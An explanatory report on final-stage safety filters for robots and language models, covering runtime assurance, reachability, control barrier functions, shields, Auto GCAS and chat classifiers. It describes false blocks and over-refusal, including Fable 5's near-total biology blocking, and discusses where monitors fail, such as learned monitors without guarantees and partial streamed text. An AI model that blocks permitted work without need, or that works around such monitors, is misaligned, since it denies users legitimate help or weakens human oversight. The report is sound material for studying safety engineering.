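# Final-stage safety filters between AI models and their actions or outputs

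## What a final-stage safety filter is

A final-stage safety filter is a separate component that checks what an AI system proposes to do or say, such as a motor command, a purchase or a paragraph of advice, before it takes effect. The filter can let the proposal through, change it or replace it. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the robotics literature, defines it as an automatic process that monitors an autonomous system while it runs and modifies its intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. Many chat systems now have such a filter too. In their case the action is text, and the failure might be giving usable instructions for making a weapon.

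The idea comes from control engineering, where designers have long paired a high-performance controller with a simpler backup. In the 1950s and 60s, Rufus Isaacs at the RAND Corporation developed the mathematics of pursuit and evasion, which some filters still use to find which situations a system can escape. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a filter with a long service record, pulls a fighter jet up when it is about to fly into the ground. According to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, testing ended in 2010 after 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, and more than 600 F-16s carried the software by 2016. Filters for language models came later and took a different form. OpenAI's Moderation API (2022) and Meta's Llama Guard (2023) are trained classifiers that sort prompts and replies into categories such as self-harm or hate speech. Ramnauth, Brščić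 and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, observe that researchers developed these filters largely separately from robotics and often rediscovered ideas that roboticists had formalised decades earlier.

### One proposal, followed through

A small wheeled robot rolling towards a wall could use a final-stage safety filter, and so could a chatbot that a child has asked for help preparing food. The robot example simplifies a car-and-wall example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). The chatbot example comes from *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024), which compares it with a self-driving car approaching stopped traffic to show that the two problems have the same structure.

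Each case has a *base model*, the component whose proposals need checking. The robot's base model is the software that picks a motor command every tenth of a second, and the chatbot's is the language model that writes the reply. Each case also has a *specification*, an explicit statement of what the filter must prevent. The robot must not touch the wall, and the chatbot must not give advice that ends with the child getting hurt. The robot's specification can be written as an inequality, but the chatbot's cannot.

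Suppose the robot is 8 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 3.9 metres per second, and that its motors can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second. The base model proposes full acceleration for a tenth of a second. The *monitor*, the part of the filter that evaluates proposals, calculates that the robot would then be moving at 4.0 metres per second with about 7.6 metres left. Stopping from that speed takes 8 metres, so braking could no longer prevent a collision. The monitor therefore rejects the proposal, and the *intervention rule* replaces it with the *fallback*, which here is full braking. If the base model had proposed braking, the filter would have passed the command through unchanged. Some intervention rules switch straight to the fallback, as this one does, while others look for the smallest change to the proposal that would satisfy the monitor.

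The chatbot's base model drafts a reply telling the child to put the food in a bowl and microwave it. None of the words are objectionable, but the child may pick a metal bowl. A monitor that predicts what the child is likely to do next would reject the draft. In Bajcsy and Fisac's example, the fallback is a corrected reply that specifies a microwave-safe bowl.

That example is hypothetical, and the chat filters now in use are blunter. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes classifiers that can decline a request and report a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The developer can then have the same request sent to another Claude model, which writes its own response instead of correcting the first model's.

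### States, safe sets and the least a filter can do

The robot's monitor did not check whether the robot was touching the wall. It checked whether the robot could still stop. To put this precisely, engineers start from the *state*, the collection of facts that suffices to predict what happens next once the action is known. For the robot, distance and speed are enough. In the notation of Hsu and colleagues, the state x changes with the action u and with a disturbance d, which stands for whatever the model cannot predict, such as wind or a worn motor:

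xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ)

The *safe set* contains the states from which the system can still avoid a violation for all future time. If F is the set of failures, the largest possible safe set is

Ω* = {x₀ : some way of acting keeps xₖ outside F for every k ≥ 0}

For the robot, this means a speed limit that depends on distance. With s metres left, the speed towards the wall must not exceed √(2s), so the limit is 4 metres per second at 8 metres and 2 metres per second at 2 metres. The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything yet but is going to.

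*Forward invariance* is the property that a system starting in the safe set never leaves it:

x₀ ∈ Ω ⟹ xₖ ∈ Ω for every k ≥ 0

This property lets a filter guarantee that the system stays inside the set at every future step without simulating all of those steps. At each step, the filter only has to check that the proposed action keeps the next state inside the set, which means the fallback would still work after that action. If it does this every time, the guarantee follows by induction. A filter may never use the fallback, as long as it never lets the base model use up the margin the fallback needs.

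A *least-restrictive filter* intervenes only when not intervening would make a violation unavoidable. Writing π* for the best possible fallback, the rule is

φ(x, u) = u if f(x, u, d) ∈ Ω* for every possible d, and π*(x) otherwise

Hsu and colleagues show that such a filter exists in principle and sacrifices no performance that the base model could have achieved safely. However, they note that computing it is infeasible for most robots of practical interest. Working filters therefore use a smaller safe set and intervene earlier than necessary. Examples include control barrier functions, shields and runtime assurance.

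Ramnauth and colleagues propose applying this framework directly to conversation. The state is the dialogue so far, plus the model's internal representations and any tools or outside context it is using. An action is a word, a whole reply or a tool call, and the safe set contains the states acceptable under the specification.

Requiring a conversation to be acceptable now is like requiring that the robot has not yet touched the wall, which is weaker than requiring that it can still stop. A conversation can be acceptable now and still leave no acceptable next reply, and Ramnauth and colleagues list an empty set of admissible replies among the cases their system must handle. This cannot happen inside the robot's safe set, because braking is always available there. Nobody has a formula like the robot's √(2s) for the boundary of a conversation's safe set. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that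 designers never fully know how a conversation will evolve or where its safe set ends, and they claim only to approximate forward invariance.

### Detecting a violation and preventing one

Hobbs and colleagues describe how an F-16 student pilot passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning called out "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the pilot's instructor, in another jet, ordered him over the radio three times to recover. These warnings were correct but had no effect, because they relied on the unconscious pilot to act. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic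 Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

The warnings detected the problem and the filter prevented the crash. Ramnauth and colleagues make the same distinction for chat systems, where a classifier supplies a diagnostic signal but a guarantee also needs a rule that restricts what the system may do next. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) object that existing guardrails for language models typically supply the detector but don't specify what should happen once it fires. The usual response is to refuse, but refusing also has consequences. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle at speed and refuses to keep steering, the car will hit the obstacle.

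This criticism seems right for systems that act in the world but a bit harsh for systems that only talk, because a chat filter that withholds a finished reply does keep that reply from reaching anyone. The filter doesn't address the rest of the conversation, though, and a flat refusal may leave a person in distress worse off. It can also act too late, because many chat systems show text as they produce it. Anthropic warns developers that a refusal can arrive after part of the answer has been sent. Its documentation tells them to discard the partial text, but the user may already have read it.

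### Why the filter is separate, and what it costs

The main argument for separation is that people may be able to check a small component with one job even when they cannot check the base model. Hobbs and colleagues apply this argument to aircraft and other machines. People verifying the filter can ignore what the base model is trying to achieve, so their work does not get harder as the base model grows more complex, and they do not have to repeat it when the base model changes. This is a large advantage in fields like commercial aviation, where designers must account for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. With learned controllers, the system is often too complex for rigorous guarantees. But Hobbs and colleagues do not offer the filter as a substitute for some confidence in the base model.

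The argument is very strong for the robot and the wall because the monitor is a single inequality. It is weaker for chat, where the monitor is usually another neural network, smaller than the base model but no easier to prove correct. Hsu and colleagues caution that learned monitors come with no guarantees even in robotics. The remaining advantages for chat are mostly practical. For instance, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which treats the model as one part of a larger system, presents outside safeguards as a way to constrain a model without the expense of retraining it. A team can also test, replace or retune the classifier on a separate schedule from the model.

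The most visible drawback is the *false block*, an intervention against an acceptable proposal. A robot can avoid collisions by never moving, but then it does nothing useful. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not merge safely onto a moderately busy highway. Anthropic deliberately accepted false blocks when it launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, reasoning that misuse could be catastrophic while false blocks were frustrating. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, biology questions went to the weaker fallback model about 85% less often in its own tests. That figure measures how often the filter intervenes, not whether more harmful requests now get through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier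 still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, and if that is right, most of the questions the first version blocked were harmless.

Filters also take time. The robot's monitor has to finish within its tenth of a second. When a chat system hands declined requests to a second model, the user has to wait through the first model's failed attempt before seeing the first word of the answer.

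The filter's dependence on its specification is probably the deepest of these problems. A filter prevents what its specification covers, under the conditions its designers assumed. The robot's speed limit assumes brakes of a certain strength, so on a wet floor the filter would approve commands that end in a collision. Engineers call the assumed conditions the operational design domain, and a guarantee holds only inside it. With language, the difficulty starts earlier, because someone first has to think of the rule. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that constraints like "metal is dangerous in microwaves" are hard to write down exhaustively.

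*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) treats this as a reason to give up on filtering finished proposals. It argues that the checker must anticipate every possible violation, which gets combinatorially harder as the range of actions grows. It proposes restricting the base model's choices in advance instead, so that unsafe actions have zero probability of being generated. This would avoid some wasted proposals. But the designers would still have to define formally which actions are unsafe, so the specification problem seems to remain.

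### How filtering differs from training and prompting

A final-stage safety filter determines which of a base model's proposed actions or outputs can take effect. The more familiar ways to influence a language model's behaviour change what the model is likely to propose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate answers, and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. In prompting, the developer gives the model written instructions before the conversation begins.

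The difference shows in unusual situations. Training examples cover a tiny part of the conversations people might have, so the resulting guarantees are, as Ramnauth and colleagues put it, statistical. A prompt cannot enforce the behaviour it requests. Small changes in wording can alter what the model does, and the model may follow instructions less reliably over a long exchange. In one of their examples, a support agent instructed to recommend professional help when signs of self-harm appear may fail to do so when the signs build up gradually over several turns. A filter that reads only the latest reply would also miss this, so a separate monitor helps only if it looks at enough of the conversation.

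Like filters, models trained to be careful refuse some harmless requests, and there is no separate component to retune when they do. But training can make the model's first proposal a good one, which a filter mostly cannot do. A well-trained chatbot would mention the microwave-safe bowl without any intervention.

Developers generally use all of these methods together, but whether the combination is enough is disputed. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment training and existing guardrails improve safety but do not reliably ensure that people can interrupt, override or redirect a running system. It proposes keeping the screening of requests at the start and adding a layer of control that stays active throughout execution and can block, redirect, pause or terminate what the system is doing.

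## How a filter decides which robot actions are safe

A filter that intervenes as late as possible can only work if the boundary of the safe set is known. A one-line formula gives that boundary for the robot and the wall, but most machines have no such formula. Roboticists have developed five main alternatives. They can pair the base model with a simple backup controller, compute the safe set numerically in advance, write down a smaller safe set as a function, search for an escape plan at every step, or replace the machine's surroundings with a finite map and work through every case.

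All of these depend on predicting what the machine can still do. Take a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second each second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), or 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, the vehicle covers another metre before it starts to slow, so the filter has to order braking at least 11 metres from the obstacle. Writing τ for the delay, the general rule is

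d(v) = vτ + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second the vehicle needs 42 metres to stop, so a fixed following distance would be far too short at some speeds and longer than necessary at others. The stopping distance also depends heavily on how hard the vehicle can brake. If a wet road halves the deceleration, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second needs 21 metres to stop instead of 11. A filter that still waits until the obstacle is 11 metres away will let the vehicle hit it at about 7 metres per second.

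### Switching to a backup controller

*Runtime assurance* is the engineering pattern of pairing an untrusted controller with a monitor and a trusted backup controller. In the version called the *Simplex architecture*, the monitor operates a switch. Either the base model's command goes through or the backup's does, with nothing in between. The filter needs the current state x, the proposed action u, a model of how the machine moves, a backup controller π, and a safe set Ω that the machine never leaves while the backup is in control. Hobbs and colleagues give the algorithm for each control cycle:

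1. Predict the next state, x′ = f(x, u).
2. If x′ is in Ω, send u to the motors.
3. Otherwise, send π(x).

Suppose the vehicle's filter runs every 0.1 seconds and the base model keeps proposing 10 metres per second. At 12.5 metres from the obstacle, the proposal would leave 11.5 metres, which is enough, so the filter allows it. One cycle later, the same proposal would leave 10.5 metres, which is too little, so the filter brakes at 11.5 metres. It brakes half a metre sooner than it otherwise would need to because it can act only once per cycle.

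This takes very little computation, since each cycle needs only one prediction and one comparison. Finding Ω is difficult, though. When engineers have no formula for it, the filter can instead simulate the next N steps from x′ with the backup in control. It passes the proposal if no simulated state is a failure and the last one lies in a small set that is known to be safe. That set might be standing still for a car, a holding circle for an aeroplane, or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Simulating one manoeuvre is usually feasible even for complicated machines, and if the surroundings change, the filter only needs new simulation settings.

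The longer the simulation runs, the more its errors grow. It also checks only a finite number of moments, so a predicted path could clip an obstacle between two of them. Engineers reduce that risk with finer time steps or an extra buffer. Neither helps if the real backup is weaker than the modelled one, as on the wet road. A Simplex filter is most likely to fail because it wrongly assumes that the real backup performs as well as the modelled one.

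The backup controller doesn't always have to be trustworthy. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design in which it can be a black box, even a neural network, because the filter checks each escape path before relying on it. If the backup fails to produce a new safe path, the machine follows the last one that passed. The checking procedure and the model it uses then have to be trusted instead.

When a filter has several backups, two of them may require conflicting manoeuvres, for example when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted airspace. One modular design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may cross the airspace boundary while avoiding the ground. A single integrated filter could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs much more to develop.

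### Computing the safe set with reachability analysis

Reachability analysis works backwards from failure to find the largest possible safe set, so the filter isn't limited to what a particular backup can achieve. Engineers first choose a margin function g(x), often the distance to the nearest obstacle, that is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere. They then compute a *safety value function* V, which gives the smallest margin the machine will have from now on if it acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as the model allows.

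This uses an idea from Rufus Isaacs's work on pursuit and evasion. Isaacs replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a pursuer catches an evader with the question of how close the pursuer gets. The closest distance also determines whether the evader is caught, and it is a number the computation can improve. For the vehicle, ignoring the brake delay, V is the distance to the obstacle minus v²/(2a). At 15 metres and 10 metres per second, V is 5, because full braking would stop the vehicle with 5 metres to spare. At 8 metres and the same speed, V is −2, and braking can no longer prevent a collision.

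For a machine without such a formula, Hsu and colleagues give the recursion

V_H(x) = g(x)

V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }

The computation runs backwards from the final time step H. At each earlier step k, a state's value V is the smaller of its current margin and the highest value the controller can guarantee at the next step under the worst disturbance d. This repeats until the values stop changing. The largest safe set Ω* is every state where V is at least zero, and the best fallback π* is the action that keeps V highest.

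Once V exists, the filter can apply the least-restrictive rule directly. It looks up the worst value the next state could have, given the current state and the proposed action, and passes the action only if that value is at least zero. The filter is least-restrictive only if the model is accurate and the numerical errors are small.

Nearly all the computation happens earlier, when V is calculated. The standard method divides the possible states into a grid and computes V at each point. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, did this for a pendulum with two state variables, angle and rotation speed. Their grid had 101 by 201 points, about 20,000 in all, and the computation took about a minute on a standard laptop. With a hundred points per variable, a machine with six variables would need a trillion points. Because the grid grows so quickly, Hsu and colleagues put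 the practical limit at about six continuous variables, and a walking robot has many more. Researchers have tried splitting large problems into smaller ones, starting from good guesses, and training neural networks to approximate V, though a learned approximation loses the original guarantee.

Within the limit, the method can handle quite aggressive behaviour. Wabersich and colleagues describe engineers using it to plan a quadrotor's backflip, during which the motors switch off and the aircraft briefly falls freely. The engineers computed which states the quadrotor could still recover from, and used this to verify that it would stay above a minimum altitude.

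The guarantee fails if a disturbance is larger than the designers allowed for, such as a gust stronger than their worst case. Allowing for larger gusts protects against this, but it shrinks the safe set and makes the filter intervene earlier, even on calm days.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* avoids computing the largest safe set. Engineers instead find a function h(x) that is positive inside some safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter then limits how quickly h may fall:

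ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under action u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = h. When the machine is deep inside the safe set, h can fall quickly, but near the edge it can fall only slowly. On the edge h cannot fall at all, so the machine cannot leave the set.

The filter takes the state and the proposed action and returns the closest action that satisfies the inequality. In symbols, it sends the u′ that solves

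minimise ‖u′ − u‖² subject to ḣ(x, u′) ≥ −α(h(x))

Suppose a robot is 2 metres from a wall, must stay at least 0.5 metres away, and takes speed commands directly. Let h be the distance minus the 0.5-metre margin, so h = 1.5. Driving towards the wall at speed v makes h fall at rate v, and with α(h) = h the inequality becomes v ≤ h. If the base model proposes 2.0 metres per second, the filter sends 1.5, the closest permitted speed.

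If the base model keeps outputting 2.0 metres per second, the robot slows down smoothly. After one second it is about 1.05 metres from the wall and moving at 0.55 metres per second. In theory it gets ever closer to the half-metre line without reaching it. A steeper α makes the filter more permissive. With α(h) = 2h, the proposed 2.0 would have passed, and the filter would have started slowing the robot only at 1.5 metres from the wall.

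The mathematics applies to continuous corrections, but real controllers update at intervals. With α(h) = h, Hsu and colleagues' condition for a digital controller requires updates less than one second apart. If the robot held its speed of 1.5 metres per second for 1.5 seconds between updates, it would travel 2.25 metres and hit the wall.

The example is also easy because the base model sets the speed. If it sets acceleration instead, distance minus margin no longer works as a barrier function, because acceleration doesn't immediately affect how fast the distance is shrinking. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this is true even if the machine has unlimited acceleration. Designers therefore have to include speed in the barrier function, h. For the report's first robot, which could change its speed by 1 metre per second each second, h = 2s − v² works, where s is the distance to the wall and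 v is the speed. The edge of the safe set is then the earlier speed limit, v = √(2s).

The filter still acts well before that limit. At 8 metres and 3 metres per second, h is 16 − 9 = 7. With α(h) = h, the inequality then limits acceleration to about 0.17 metres per second squared. A Simplex filter would allow the full 1 metre per second squared, because the robot is still 1 metre per second below its limit.

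When the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as motor forces usually do, the optimisation is a small quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. Wabersich and colleagues describe a racing drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour, whose filter corrected the pilot's commands using only its onboard computer and sensors. If a gust pushes the machine just outside the safe set, the inequality also helps it recover by forcing h to rise again.

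Finding a valid h is the hard part. It must never require more than the motors can deliver, otherwise the optimisation has no solution and the guarantee no longer holds. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a separate backup controller for that case. There is still no general method for finding h for complex machines with limited motors. Using the safety value function V as h gives both the largest safe set and smooth corrections, but it requires computing V.

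### Filters that keep an escape plan

A *predictive filter* looks for a way out while the machine is running. At every cycle it searches for a sequence of actions w₀, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁ that starts as close as possible to the base model's proposal and ends somewhere safe:

minimise ‖w₀ − u‖

subject to x₀ = the current state, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, wᵢ), every xᵢ outside F, and xₙ in B

F is the set of failures, as before, and B is a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still. The filter sends only the first action, w₀, to the motors. If the proposed action u can start a workable plan, w₀ equals u and the filter changes nothing. The filter plans again at the next cycle, so the machine may never carry out the rest of any plan. If the search for a plan fails, the machine follows the rest of the last successful plan, which still leads to B.

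A Simplex filter that simulates its backup also checks whether the robot can escape danger, but only by using that backup. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second, 9 metres from an obstacle, can no longer stop in time, so a filter whose only backup is braking must intervene earlier. A predictive filter can let the vehicle get that close if there is room to steer around the obstacle, because its search includes steering.

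The search takes a lot of computation. On the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues found that searching for a plan of 20 steps, each 0.05 seconds long, increased the computing needed during operation by several orders of magnitude. Shorter plans need less computing, but they make the safe set smaller because fewer states can reach B within the plan. Longer plans enlarge the safe set until it is as large as possible.

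The plan relies on a model of how the machine moves. If the model is wrong, the machine may drift from its predicted path and hit something the plan avoided. *Tube* methods plan a path surrounded by a band wide enough to contain every deviation the designers expect, and the filter has to keep the whole band clear of obstacles. This restores the guarantee for errors up to the assumed size, but the filter may rule out gaps that the machine could have passed through safely.

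The same approach can work in places the robot has not mapped. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter that treats unseen space as occupied and passes an action only if the robot could still stop afterwards within space it has seen to be clear. The vehicle with the 0.1-second delay would need to see 11 metres of clear road to travel at 10 metres per second. If its sensors could see only 6 metres ahead, the filter would limit it to about 7.3 metres per second. The guarantee covers only obstacles that stay still, because a moving one, such as a child running into the road, could enter space that was clear when the robot looked.

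### Shields

A *shield* is a filter that engineers compute from a finite model of the environment. The model divides the environment into separate states, such as cells on a map, and lists the states each action can lead to from a given state. Computer scientists call the automated analysis of such models *model checking*. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains the method with a delivery drone that moves between grid cells and must not hit a building. Wind can push the drone off course, so one action may have several outcomes.

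For an absolute guarantee, the designers treat the wind as an opponent that always does its worst. The algorithm then works backwards:

1. Mark every state that violates the specification, here the cells with buildings, as dangerous.
2. Add every state from which, whatever the drone does, the wind could move it into a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

In the example, buildings occupy cells 5A and 5B. Cell 4A is empty, but whether the drone flies north or east from there, the wind could carry it into 5B. Cell 4A is therefore also dangerous, and the next round may add cells that lead to it. The states that remain at the end form the safe set. For each of these states, the shield outputs a list of permitted actions, which are those that keep the drone in the safe set whatever the wind does.

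A shield can use this list of forbidden actions in two ways. It can act as a final-stage filter, replacing the base model's choice if it is forbidden, or it can give the base model the list beforehand. The second method leaves the choice among safe actions to the base model, but the model's software has to be able to accept the list. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* proposes a similar method for software agents.

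The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but the model grows very quickly. A drone on a map of 1,000 cells has 1,000 possible positions. Adding a second drone gives a million combinations, and a third gives a billion. Current methods can handle billions of states, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but real applications may need far more. Designers can shrink the model by leaving out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature or the delivery address.

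That simplification can also make a shield fail. If wind can carry the drone two cells but the model allows for only one, the drone may leave the safe set even when it takes only permitted actions. The shield's rules don't cover such states, so it needs a fallback, such as landing or taking whichever action looks least dangerous.

An opponent that always does its worst can also leave the drone with no safe action. Probabilistic shields are less strict. They permit an action if the chance of failure within a set number of steps stays below a limit, assuming the drone behaves as safely as possible afterwards. But the shield checks each choice afresh, without counting past risks. Suppose the limit is 10% over four steps, and a risky action is acceptable once but not repeatedly. If the drone takes the action and survives, the shield permits it again, so the drone could take the risk at every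 step and exceed the overall limit. Keeping a running total of the risk would prevent this, but such policies are harder to compute and can forbid an action because of earlier risks that turned out fine.

### The same pendulum under four filters

Wabersich and colleagues compared most of these methods on one pendulum, balanced upright on a motor. The filter had to keep the pendulum within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) of vertical and limit its rotation speed. For the first six seconds, the base controller pushed as hard as it could, first one way and then the other, which would have broken the limits without a filter. All four filters kept the pendulum safe, but they differed in how much they interfered with the controller.

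| Filter | Safe set | Commands | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a simple backup | Small, far from the angle limits | Rapid switching | Very little during operation |
| Reachability | Close to the largest possible | Less switching | About a minute beforehand |
| Control barrier function | Notably smaller than with reachability | Smooth | One small optimisation per step |
| Predictive filter, 20 steps | Close to the largest possible | Smooth | A much larger search at every step |

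Among these, the predictive filter changed the base controller's commands least overall when it planned 20 steps ahead and most when it planned only two. So the length of the plan mattered more here than the choice between a predictive filter and a method that needs less computation. But a pendulum with two variables is a very easy test for reachability, so engineers can't use this ranking to choose a filter for a machine with twenty.

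The researchers also computed an ideal filter that had access to every future command in advance. It overrode the controller for less than two seconds at the start and then let every command through. The ordinary filters intervened only when danger was close, and they ended up intervening more in total. This is a limit of the least-restrictive rule, which minimises interference at each moment without accounting for what the base model will propose later. A real filter usually can't do better, because it has no information about those later commands.

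### Chattering and over-caution

The rapid switching in the table is called *chattering*. It happens when the base model keeps proposing actions that would cross the edge of the safe set. For example, a car's software might always propose closing the gap to the lorry ahead. At the edge of the safe set, the filter brakes hard and the gap opens slightly. The next proposal is now safe, so the filter passes it, the gap closes and the filter brakes again. Each decision is correct, but the repeated hard braking jolts the car, wears out the brakes and alarms the passengers.

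One remedy is to keep the backup in control for a minimum time. A *latched* filter keeps it in control until the machine meets a release condition, such as reaching a clear path or being checked by a person. If the backup stays in control too long, the base model rarely controls the machine. Engineers can also blend the two commands as the machine nears the edge of the safe set, or use a control barrier function, which starts correcting early and gently. Correcting early gives up some of the safe set, as the robot held to an acceleration of 0.17 shows. Engineers can also design the base model to account for the filter. Hsu and colleagues describe planners for self-driving cars that anticipate the filter's interventions and swerve gently beforehand, so the filter intervenes less.

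A filter can be too cautious for several reasons, and their effects add up. The safe set may be smaller than necessary, the designers may have added buffers for model errors, and the worst case they planned for may almost never happen. If they assume wet brakes on every trip, the vehicle from the start of the section brakes at 21 metres even on dry roads, where 11 would be enough.

People make this problem worse because they are hard to predict. If a robot assumes that any pedestrian might step into its path at any moment, it may have no movement it can treat as safe, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*. Some filters use observations of how people behave to narrow the range of human movements they prepare for. This lets the robot move, but Hsu and colleagues warn that the permanent safety guarantee is usually lost unless the designers make further assumptions about human behaviour.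 This trade-off seems unavoidable to me in crowds, where guaranteeing safety against every possible human action would often require the robot to stand still.

### A filter in service: automatic ground-collision avoidance

Auto GCAS, which recovered the unconscious student pilot's F-16, is a Simplex filter with a human pilot in place of the base model. It repeatedly predicts the path the jet would take if a recovery began now and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the terrain or the buffer, the software takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the jet is on course to clear the ground.

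The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre. Engineers can check a fixed manoeuvre in advance, it needs little computing power, and pilots recognise it from their training, though a search might sometimes find a better escape. Other aircraft need more options. Hobbs and colleagues mention experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft that consider three or more manoeuvres, and a related system for avoiding other aircraft that considers nine. A filter with several options can wait to intervene until only one of them would still work.

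The designers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but ranking it last makes sense because pilots could switch the system off, and it would then prevent none. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so.

To decide how late the system should act, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before the recovery would have just scraped the ground. From the results, they chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so an automatic recovery that starts with less time left shouldn't get in the way. Pilots can also choose a mode for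 low flying that has smaller buffers and gives less protection.

Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when the jet is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, and when a supporting sensor or subsystem has failed. Many safety systems are *fail-closed*, meaning that a fault blocks the action they were checking. A fault in Auto GCAS instead leaves the pilot in control. This leaves an unconscious pilot unprotected, but it makes sense when the pilot is conscious, because a filter with a faulty navigation sensor might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

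Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, says it can prevent 98% of such F-16 deaths. Air Combat Command reports test pull-ups over 103 flights, which support the narrower claim that the manoeuvre works when the system triggers it. These tests can't show how often the system would trigger in real emergencies, including those where a sensor has failed or the pilot has switched the system off.

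The service record is more persuasive because the emergencies were real. In June 2020, an F-22 pilot flying on instruments over Alaska became disoriented and would probably have crashed without the software, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 11 aircraft saved, while EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports 12 F-16s and three F-22s. These figures include only successes, so working out what share of crashes the system prevents would also require the number of equipped jets that hit the ground anyway.

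The Air Force extended the system to the F-35 in 2019, and Weber expects it eventually to protect more than 3,200 of those jets. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version in April 2026, according to Teichmann (2026), in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*.

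## Filters for robots driven by learned and language-based models

A robot arm clearing a kitchen table has no equivalent of the terrain map and accurate flight model that Auto GCAS relies on in the F-16. The arm's base model may be a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the sponge in the basket" and outputs arm movements. Developers mostly train these models to imitate recordings of people steering the robot through the task.

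The filters in the previous section need a state, a way to predict the next state, a definition of failure and a safe set. For a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, engineers start with none of these. The camera can't show where the sweets are inside the bag, nobody has usable equations for how the bag will fold, and a spill is easy to recognise in a photograph but hard to define as a distance. Researchers therefore learn some or all of these parts from data, and each learned part weakens the guarantee.

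*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) reports that safety constraints in a robot's instructions can have little effect on the movements its model produces. The model's training may have included no examples that pair such a constraint with the right behaviour. This is a reason to use a filter, even though telling the robot to be careful would be simpler.

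### Learning the safety value by trial and error

In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) kept an explicit definition of failure and learned the safety value. Their *human-centred safety filter* shares control of a racing car with a human driver in the realistic simulator Assetto Corsa. The driver takes the place of the base model. A failure means leaving the track or touching another car, so the margin g(x) is the smaller of the distances to the track edge and to the nearest car. But the filter's input has 133 numbers, including speed, tyre slip and the other car's position, which is far too many to compute the safety value on a grid.

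The researchers instead trained a neural network by reinforcement learning. For more than three weeks the training software drove the simulated car, which it often put into dangerous situations on purpose. The network learned to approximate

Q(x, u) = min{ g(x), max_u′ Q(f(x, u), u′) }

This is the smallest margin the car will have if it takes action u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The safety value V(x) is the highest Q available in state x. Nobody had to write down f, because the simulator supplied each next state during training. The filter doesn't need f while driving either, because Q already accounts for the consequences of each action. It solves

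minimise ‖u − u_human‖² subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

Here γ is a number, at least 0 and less than 1, that limits how much of the margin one action may use. If the margin V is 2 and γ is 0.9, the filter accepts any steering and pedal input that keeps the margin at 1.8 or more. If the driver's input would leave less, the filter applies the nearest input that satisfies the limit. This is a control barrier function with V as h.

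Eighty-three people drove in the simulator with the human-centred filter, with no filter, or with a last-resort filter that used the same learned network but took over completely when V reached zero. The human-centred filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter (30.3% of the driving time against 19.7%), but its average change to the driver's input was smaller (0.184 against 0.305, on a scale where steering and each pedal run from −1 to 1). Drivers also liked it more and reported a stronger sense of control, so comparing the two filters only by how often they intervened would have been misleading.

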